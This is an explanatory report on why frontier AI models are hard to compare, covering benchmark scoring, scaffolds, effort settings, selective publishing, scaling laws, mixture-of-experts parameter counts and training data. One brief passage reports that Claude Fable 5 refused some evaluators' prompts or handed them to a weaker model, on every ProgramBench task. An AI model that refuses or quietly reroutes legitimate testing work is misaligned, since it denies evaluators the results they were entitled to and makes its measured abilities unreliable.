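# Comparing frontier AI models that share no benchmarks, and what specification tables can tell a reader

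## What is compared when two AI models are compared?

People compare two AI models to find out which is more capable, in general or at a particular kind of work. This report covers language models, which are programs that read and write text, and the agents built on them, which also run code, operate computers and carry out long tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each company publishes descriptions of its models, which usually cover what went into a model, such as its size or the chips used to train it, and how it did on tests. Anyone who wants to rank models from different companies has to work from these two kinds of information.

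### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers, and they make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is named for its 405 billion parameters. In some designs, known as mixture-of-experts models, only some of the parameters are used for a given piece of text. A training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the model makes an error.

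The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes as one unit. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the report.

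Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more, as if it were writing a quiz. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises the rest. For some tasks the reward comes from human judgements, while for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

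Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Unlike a chip count, it measures work done rather than equipment.

Bengio and colleagues report that until about the start of 2025, most improvement in AI models came from larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Since then, they report, a growing share has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A set of university slides, *How models are made*, lists among common misunderstandings the belief that training is one process, with "more parameters, more data, run for longer", which was closer to the truth a few years ago. Two developers could therefore start from identical base models and finish with models that have the same parameter count but quite different abilities.

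### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score is its result on one run, or its average over several. GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 difficult science questions with four answer choices each, and the score is the percentage the model gets right.

A benchmark score also depends on the scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results from elsewhere, gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Its score reflected its failure to follow the answer format as well as its knowledge of physics and chemistry.

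Other benchmarks test whole jobs. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has a model repair real software and then runs tests on the repaired code. A model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to do such a job. The scaffold is software that prompts the model, gives it tools such as a file editor, and returns the result of each action to it until the job is over. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run).

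Another factor is test-time compute, the computation a model may use while it works on a task. Current models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and longer chains tend to give better answers on hard problems but cost more. Most developers let users choose an effort setting that controls how much of this reasoning the model does. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) used three settings to have OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawings cost about 12, 18 and 89 cents. The model's parameters were the same each time, but it generated far more tokens at the top setting.

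Scores also depend on effort. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reviews the results that Anthropic published for its newest model in November 2026. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at the "High" effort setting and 49.1% at "Xhigh". Each score applies only to a particular configuration of model, scaffold, effort level and test version. A column heading may also name the wrong configuration. Vonk points out that in the cybersecurity and biology rows of the results table, the numbers under Fable 5.2 come from Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, which most customers cannot get.

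### Inputs and results

Parameters, training tokens, chips and training compute are inputs, while scores are results. Inputs affect what a model can do only through how training uses them, so a wasteful developer can use a lot of them and get little in return. They can help explain or predict a score, but they are not part of it, just as the hours a student spends revising are not part of the exam mark.

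A specification table, which lists a model's published properties, is easy to misread when it also includes test scores. Counting the rows in which each model has the larger number means very little, because test scores measure ability while some other rows measure the resources used to reach it. One model may lead on parameters, data and chips because its developer needed more of all three to reach the same ability.

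A subtler mistake arises when a table lists every model's parameter count but lacks one model's score on a benchmark. If that model is the bigger one, readers tend to assume it would probably have scored better. They may be right, but this is an uncertain prediction from an input, and the table makes it easy to mistake for a measurement.

The input rows also have gaps. Bengio and colleagues find that the public knows little about how most leading models were developed, partly because developers protect trade secrets, and that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent. Kaplan similarly remarks that laboratories rarely share measurements taken at the end of pretraining.

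Price, speed and the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) are common entries that describe the product on sale and are neither inputs nor results in this sense. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and sells data about them, lists a score of 65 on the company's own index close to a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a context window of a million tokens and an output speed of 103 tokens a second. Developers also present results alongside product details. The opening paragraphs of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mention two solved problems in black hole physics shortly before a 30% gain in speed and a price cut. Price and speed may matter more than any score to a customer with a particular job and a budget, but they are not evidence that one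 model can do something that another cannot.

### Which tests two models share

Two models' results can be related in three ways, and how useful a comparison is depends mainly on which one applies.

The best comparison gives both models the same test under the same conditions, which normally requires one organization to run both. Artificial Analysis gives a common set of tests to models from all the large developers. In its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 comes first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Because the scores are on one scale, the differences between them are meaningful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a smaller comparison of the same type, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office.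 None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, so even the top model in a sound ranking may not be good enough for the job.

"The same conditions" is also a matter of degree. Artificial Analysis compares the leading models at their top effort settings, which can use very different amounts of computation. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on the index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Whether the comparison is fair depends on if the reader wants to know the most a model can do or what it can do with a given amount of computation.

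More often, two models have been tested on the same benchmark under different conditions. In October 2024 Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot say which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompts and settings they used. If another developer had reported 60% for its own model, that model would have ranked below Claude on Anthropic's figure and above it on Epoch AI's.

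Differences in how two models were tested can be hard to spot. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result left out nine tasks in which a fallback model had been used, so the two scores do not cover exactly the same tasks. Engineers at Anthropic found that scores can also depend on the memory limit of the machine running the test, which few readers would think of. If the limit is strict, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, and the attempt is counted as the model's failure.

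When developers publish few details about how they tested their models, readers cannot tell how alike the conditions were. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, discusses a week in which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. On published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked first in agentic coding, followed by GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie does not believe this ranking and attributes much of the confusion to scores published with very little information about scaffold, prompts, tools or method.

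That leaves models with no test in common. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and they generally score their own models. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* made this complaint when GPT-4o was OpenAI's strongest model, and it still holds. All fourteen rows of the table that Vonk examined were Anthropic's own measurements, and seven of them had a dash for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, it no longer separates them, so testers move on to a harder one, which they may never give to the older models. Some tests cost too much for outsiders to run, and outsiders can't test a model that its developer uses only internally.

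Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Running every benchmark on every model would take more than 15,000 separate evaluations.

### Two invented models

The table below describes two models, A and B, from two different developers. The models, the benchmarks and all the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 billion | 1.8 trillion |
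| Training data | 15 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Chips used in training | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Score on benchmark X | 80% | not tested |
| Score on benchmark Y | not tested | 40% |

One reader looks at the bottom two rows and decides that A is the better model, perhaps twice as good, since 80 is twice 40. Another looks at the top three rows and chooses B, which has three times the parameters, twice the data and three times the chips. A third suspects that Y is a much harder test than X and that B's 40% may be the more impressive result, but the table gives no way to check this. Even if all the figures are accurate, which model, if either, can a reader conclude is more capable?

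## Why can scores on different benchmarks not be set side by side?

A benchmark score depends on the tasks as much as on the model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing the model of that name, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test. So 40% on one test may well take more ability than 80% on another, as the third reader of the invented table suspected. A simple formula shows what that reader would need to know.

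### A formula for scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one unit below it scores 27%.

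The slope, α, reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, α is large, and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. If some are easy and others hard, α is small and scores rise gradually.

The formula resembles those of item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions. It assumes that a single number captures a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. But the assumption makes models easier to compare, because it gives "more capable" one definite meaning. If two scores can't settle the ranking even under that assumption, they can't settle it when models have different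 strengths.

### Models A and B again

Rearranging the formula gives a model's distance above or below a benchmark's difficulty:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose that α is 1 for both benchmarks. Model A scored 80% on benchmark X, and ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, so A's ability is 1.39 units above the difficulty of X. Model B scored 40% on Y, and ln(0.4/0.6) is −0.41, so B is 0.41 units below the difficulty of Y. Subtracting one from the other gives

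C(A) − C(B) = 1.79 − (D(Y) − D(X))

A is more capable if Y is less than 1.79 units harder than X, and B is more capable if Y is more than 1.79 units harder. The next table uses four values for the difference in difficulty.

| How much harder Y is than X | Score B would get on X | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 40% | A, by 1.79 |
| 1 unit | 64% | A, by 0.79 |
| 1.79 units | 80% | neither |
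| 3 units | 93% | B, by 1.21 |

All four rows fit the published scores perfectly. There are two scores and four unknowns (two abilities and two difficulties), so the scores alone cannot determine which row is right. Giving A ten more tests that B has never taken would not help, because each one adds one score and at least one new unknown, the test's difficulty.

Real cases have more unknowns than this. The slopes may differ. With a slope of 0.5 for X, A's 80% would put it 2.77 units above the difficulty of X instead of 1.39. The lowest likely score may also be above zero. If X is a four-choice test and the curve starts at the 25% that guessing gets, A is only 1.01 units above the difficulty of X.

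In extreme cases, such as school arithmetic against university physics, a reader can tell which benchmark is harder by looking at the questions. But people's sense of what is hard is an unreliable guide to what is hard for a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that almost no one could solve, and 41.4% of AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows that most office workers would expect to be easier.

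### Groups of models with nothing to connect them

The argument extends to any number of models. We can represent the models and benchmarks as points in a graph, with a line between a model and a benchmark whenever someone has published that model's score on it. A line connects A to X and another connects B to Y, but no path connects the two pairs.

Within a connected piece, the position of zero is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The size of the unit is also arbitrary, because halving all the abilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving one benchmark, an old test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice shifts and rescales all the models in the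 piece together, so their order stays the same.

Two unconnected pieces each need their own zero and their own unit, and nothing in the scores relates them. Adding 5 to B and Y alone would put B far ahead of A, yet every prediction would match the data as well as before. Chess ratings have the same problem. If two clubs' members only play within their own club, a rating of 1,800 in one may be worth 1,500 in the other, and no one could tell from the clubs' results.

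Software can produce numbers that look comparable even when no scores connect two groups of models. Ho and colleagues fit their formula with a procedure that adds a small penalty for large values, a common way of keeping estimates stable. Given two unconnected groups, such a procedure would still produce a number for every model, but the order of models across the groups would come from the penalty rather than from evidence. Readers can better judge whether to trust such a ranking if they know which scores connect the models.

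Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared only if other results connect them, such as those of a third model tested on both. If the benchmarks' slopes are also unknown, one connecting model is not enough.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Even a score on the right benchmark can give very little information, because the curve relating ability to score is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. With a slope of 1, a model at 50% that gains one unit of ability rises to 73%, or about 46 more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. The same gain takes a model from 99% to 99.6%, or roughly one more correct answer, which could easily be luck.

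The formula gives no finite value for ability when a model scores 100%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench therefore sets a lower limit on its skill at such tasks but no upper limit. A score of 0% sets only an upper limit. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both get 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. They also point out that two far stronger models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande.

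New benchmarks have this problem too. Few models do well on them at first, so most available scores fall on the flat bottom part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and their estimates for these are also the most uncertain. Under the formula, overestimating Y's difficulty would make B look better than it is.

A reader may learn little from a benchmark even when two models share it. In OpenAI's table, all six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a spread of about seven questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second with 95.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, the same six models range from 19.1% to 57.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is last. It may be better at science questions than at coding, but the gaps on GPQA Diamond are too small to show it.

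### Why developers leave gaps

Developers choose which scores to publish, and they want their models to look good, so a reader can't treat the published scores as a fair sample.

Suppose two models are equally capable overall, and each beats the other on 10 of 20 tests. If the first developer publishes only the 10 tests that its model won, every figure in its table is correct, but the table shows its model winning all 10. If the differences between the two models' scores follow a bell curve around zero, the average published lead is about 0.8 standard deviations, although the true average is zero.

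Developers have done milder versions of this. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), noticed that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to present Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. A developer can also choose which version of a rival to show. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo was already out and beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. A developer can even leave a rival out. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.2 did not compare the model on any benchmarks with Gemini 3, which it was released to compete with, although the company shared some figures with journalists at a briefing.

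Chan thought that Anthropic's table for Claude 3 would mislead a reader only slightly. After using the models, he judged that Claude 3 was probably slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time, as the table suggested.

OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows, 27 of which include a model from another company. At least one of those models beats Astra in 5 of the 27. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 appears in 17 rows, and Astra does better in 15 of them. One of the two exceptions is the Artificial Analysis index, where Fable 5.1 leads by 65.7 to 61.2. The choice of tests can therefore reverse the order of two leading models, since Astra is well ahead by row count but behind on the index. This does not prove that OpenAI's choice was slanted, because the index is also somebody's selection of tests, and OpenAI, to its credit, published the unfavourable score.

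In November, Anthropic's table was consistent with the Artificial Analysis index. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's two new models came first on 13 of the table's 15 score lines, and Fable 5.2 also ranked first on the index. A developer's table clearly has some value, but the number of rows its model wins is a poor measure of how far ahead that model is.

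Many of the gaps have ordinary causes. Developers drop tests that have become too easy, and they have to consider cost. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 at its top setting averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on its index. On FrontierCode 2.0, according to Franzen, the average cost per task rose from $6.72 at the High setting to $44.70 at Max, so developers have some reason not to run every rival at full effort.

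Other scores are missing because of timing or access. Anthropic could not have included GPT-6.2 Astra in its November table, because OpenAI released that model eight days later. According to Franzen, Google had given only a limited group access to Gemini 4 Carbon when Fable 5.2 came out, which may explain some of Gemini's missing scores.

Safeguards can also interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened with every task. A tester can then publish a score that partly reflects another model's answers, or publish nothing.

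A missing score is weak evidence of a bad one. For example, if half of all results were disappointing, and developers left out 60% of those and 30% of the good ones, two thirds of the missing scores would be disappointing. A reader should think a little less of a model for each unexplained gap, but assuming a low score would be wrong a third of the time in this example.

### How many benchmarks leading models share

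*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in 2022 by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University, compared 30 models on a core set of scenarios such as answering questions and summarising news. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of just 17.9% of these scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. The Stanford researchers ran the tests themselves and raised the average to 96%.

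Published scores remained sparse. The data that Ho and colleagues used in 2025 contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the 6,802 possible, even after they had removed every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. If the scores had been spread evenly, two models picked at random would have shared between one and two benchmarks on average. In practice, scores cluster on popular tests, so some pairs share many benchmarks and others share none.

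A table from R&D World (2026), compiled in June from the developers' documents, lists seven benchmarks but gives scores for both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on only three. For SWE-bench Verified, it lists a score of 95.0% for Fable 5 and none for GPT-5.5.

The GPT-6 Astra table is much larger, and it allows a count for each pair of models.

| Pair of models | Rows with a score for both, out of 40 |
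|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 |

Thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model. Eight rows are labelled as internal tests, which OpenAI built for its own use, so other developers are unlikely to report results on them. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash share seven rows, but these cover fewer than seven distinct areas because four are coding tests, including two versions of the same benchmark. A fifth row is the Artificial Analysis index, which is a combination of tests.

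Anthropic's November table has figures for all three developers on seven of its fourteen benchmarks, going by Vonk's count of the dashes. The benchmarks named in news coverage overlap even less. Newsroom America's account of the GPT-6.2 launch mentions Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index, FrontierCode 2.0, LifeVal and a legal benchmark. Of these, only FrontierCode 2.0 also appears in Franzen's and Vonk's accounts of the Fable 5.2 launch, though the full announcements may share more benchmarks.

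Benchmarks that share a name can also be different tests, as FrontierCode 1.1 and FrontierCode 2.0 are. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 in OpenAI's table and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Anthropic's. A reader who overlooked the version number might conclude that the model had got worse.

The leading American models share benchmarks, and pairs like A and B, with none in common, are now uncommon among them. Such pairs are easier to find outside that group. Neither OpenAI's September table nor Anthropic's November table has a column for any open-weight model, including those from Chinese developers. Anyone who wants to compare one of these with Astra or Fable 5.2 has to look for scores elsewhere, often from different test versions and settings, or rely on what the developers disclose about size and training.

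## What do parameter counts and training-data sizes say about a model's ability?

For several years, readers could rank language models fairly well by parameter count, because bigger models were usually better and size was the main published number that differed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that models improve along smooth power laws as their size, training data and computing power grow, a pattern that held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers responded mainly by building bigger models and hardly changed the amount of data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Jurassic had 178 billion and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

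### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether developers were right to spend so much of their computing power on size. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. (A and B here have nothing to do with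 the invented models A and B.)

The formula implied that Gopher was far too large for its data. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as many tokens with about the same training compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
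| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (with E, rounded) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but its larger training set lowers it by much more. A loss of 1.993 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of 13.6% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 1.937 corresponds to 14.4%.

Chinchilla was clearly a better model than Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%.

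In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected these constants. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and DeepMind's paper had rounded the constants too much. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these, the formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but the gap is less than half as large as before.

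The correction also removed an inconsistency. The original constants implied that the best use of a training budget was about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, a ratio developers still quote. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately go far past it because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A low parameter count may therefore reflect a plan to serve many users cheaply.

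### One recipe at a time

The formula has only two variables because Hoffmann and colleagues kept almost everything else the same. According to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers usually study such laws with the architecture and training data held fixed. If either changes, the formula's constants may change too. Even Gopher and Chinchilla differed in more than parameter count and amount of training data, since DeepMind also made slight changes to the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of text.

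Predicted loss can be a poor guide to test scores when models come from different laboratories. With the original constants, GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.002, only 0.009 worse than Gopher's, while the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is six times as large. Yet GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and trailed Gopher by 16 points, about twice Chinchilla's lead over Gopher. The more likely explanation is that OpenAI and DeepMind used different data and methods, which the formula leaves out, though test scores also need not rise evenly as loss falls.

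Predictions also get worse for models trained with much more compute than the runs used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes fitting the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and testing it on larger ones, up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The errors grew with the gap in compute. The gap between today's frontier models and the runs behind the 2022 formula is much larger than 50 times.

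The formula can still give a rough estimate of how much model B, from the invented table, might gain from its larger inputs. If both developers had used DeepMind's 2022 recipe, the formula with the corrected constants would give a loss of 1.887 for model A, with 600 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and 1.868 for model B, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. Three times the parameters and twice the data lower the predicted loss by 0.019, less than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A modestly better recipe for model A could cancel out that difference, and recipes have improved a great deal since 2022.

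### Total and active parameters

The calculation for A and B also assumed that both models are dense, which means they use every parameter to process every token. Most leading models whose designs are public are now mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a learned router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process that token.

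Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give a simplified way to count the parameters of a model with n experts, of which k process each token:

total parameters = shared parameters + n × parameters per expert

active parameters = shared parameters + k × parameters per expert

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses four at a time. OpenAI lists 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.13 billion active ones. These totals imply about 0.90 billion parameters per expert, summed across all layers, and about 1.5 billion shared parameters. Each token uses 4.4% of the model's parameters but only 3.1% of its experts, because every token also uses the shared parameters.

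The active share varies widely, as figures collected by Tao and colleagues show.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 27.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1.00 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.60 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
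| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.80 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Kimi K2.5 has almost twice as many total parameters as Nemotron 3 Ultra, but Nemotron has more active ones, so which model is bigger depends on which count is used. If a table lists only a total of 1.8 trillion parameters for model B, the active count could be about 55 billion at DeepSeek's ratio of active to total parameters, or about 500 billion at Mixtral's.

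Tao and colleagues warn that developers round parameter counts and do not all count the same components. The problem is older than mixture-of-experts models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies three ways to read the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper, although Chinchilla's main results hold under all three.

### What each count contributes

Recent experiments suggest that total parameters matter most for remembering facts, while active parameters matter more for reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained families of small mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts from 8 to 256 and the number used per token from 2 to 16.

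As Nakamura and colleagues added experts to their models, training loss fell steadily, and so did the error rate on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, improved at first and then got worse. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at math. Reasoning accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for the amount of data they used. They suggest that in larger models, each expert is trained on too little text.

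Nakamura and colleagues also checked whether later stages would remove the effect. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the mathematics scores, but the decline in the largest models remained. Coding tests showed a similar pattern. However, these models are small by current standards, and the researchers expect that with more data the best design could have a smaller share of active parameters, even for reasoning.

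Work on knowledge also suggests that total parameters matter, not just active ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examines how well small models can still define rare words after heavy compression, which stores each parameter with less precision. Two mixture-of-experts models still performed well, while dense models with a similar number of active parameters lost many definitions. Two models are a small sample, but the paper also discusses an earlier experiment with a 32-expert model that used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Its storage capacity was lower than that of a dense model of the same total size by a factor of only 1.3, compared with about eleven if only active parameters counted.

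*MobileMoE* (2026) reports results for models small enough to run on a phone. MobileMoE-M, a mixture-of-experts model with 528 million active parameters, averaged 55.4 on 14 tests. Qwen3.5 2B, a dense model with 3.6 times as many active parameters, averaged 53.3. Mixture-of-experts models had their largest advantage on knowledge and reading. Since different developers trained the two models, some of the difference may come from how they were trained.

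More active parameters don't always improve performance either. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds active size to the scaling formula as a third variable. With the total number of parameters fixed, performance declines once the active share passes a certain point, because the model then has fewer, larger experts and fewer ways to combine them.

A reader who knows both the total and active parameter counts can make a slightly better guess about a model's ability than one who knows only the total. If two models shared a training recipe, the one with more total parameters would probably answer more factual questions correctly, and the one with more active parameters might do better on reasoning problems.

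### What a token count measures

Training-data sizes are hard to compare even though every developer counts in tokens. Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a token in one system may hold more text than a token in another. Suppose model A's tokens average five characters and model B's average four. Then A's 15 trillion tokens contain 75 trillion characters, and B's 30 trillion contain 120 trillion. B has twice as many tokens but only 1.6 times as much text. The ratio would also change with the language and the amount of computer code in the data. For the same reason, losses per token are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers.

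The token count also includes repeated text. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes through DeepMind's Wikipedia text and 1.24 through its main web collection. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their claims about other datasets to training that uses the data no more than once. Later passes over a text generally improve a model less than the first, and a developer with a small collection can reach any token count by repeating it.

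The quality of training data also affects a model's ability, but specification tables rarely indicate it. A developer that discards most web pages as spam or near-copies will report fewer tokens than one that keeps everything, and may end up with the better model. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with higher-quality data.

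Synthetic data, which is text written by a model, makes the token count even harder to interpret because every token counts equally, however useful it is. Ten machine-written versions of one encyclopedia article add ten articles' worth of tokens but no new facts, though the variety may help a model learn the original facts. A million worked mathematics problems, kept only if a program confirms the answers, may be more useful than the same amount of ordinary web text.

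### Distillation and post-training

Developers can also train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), a method called distillation. In one form, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. These contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. For instance, they can show that two other words were almost as likely. In another form, the teacher writes solutions to problems, and the developer trains the student on the best ones.

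Either way, the student benefits from computing power and data that its row in the table leaves out. A 10-billion-parameter student may outperform a 30-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on more text, and the table would not explain why. Some developers disclose that they used a teacher, but when they don't, a reader can't easily tell.

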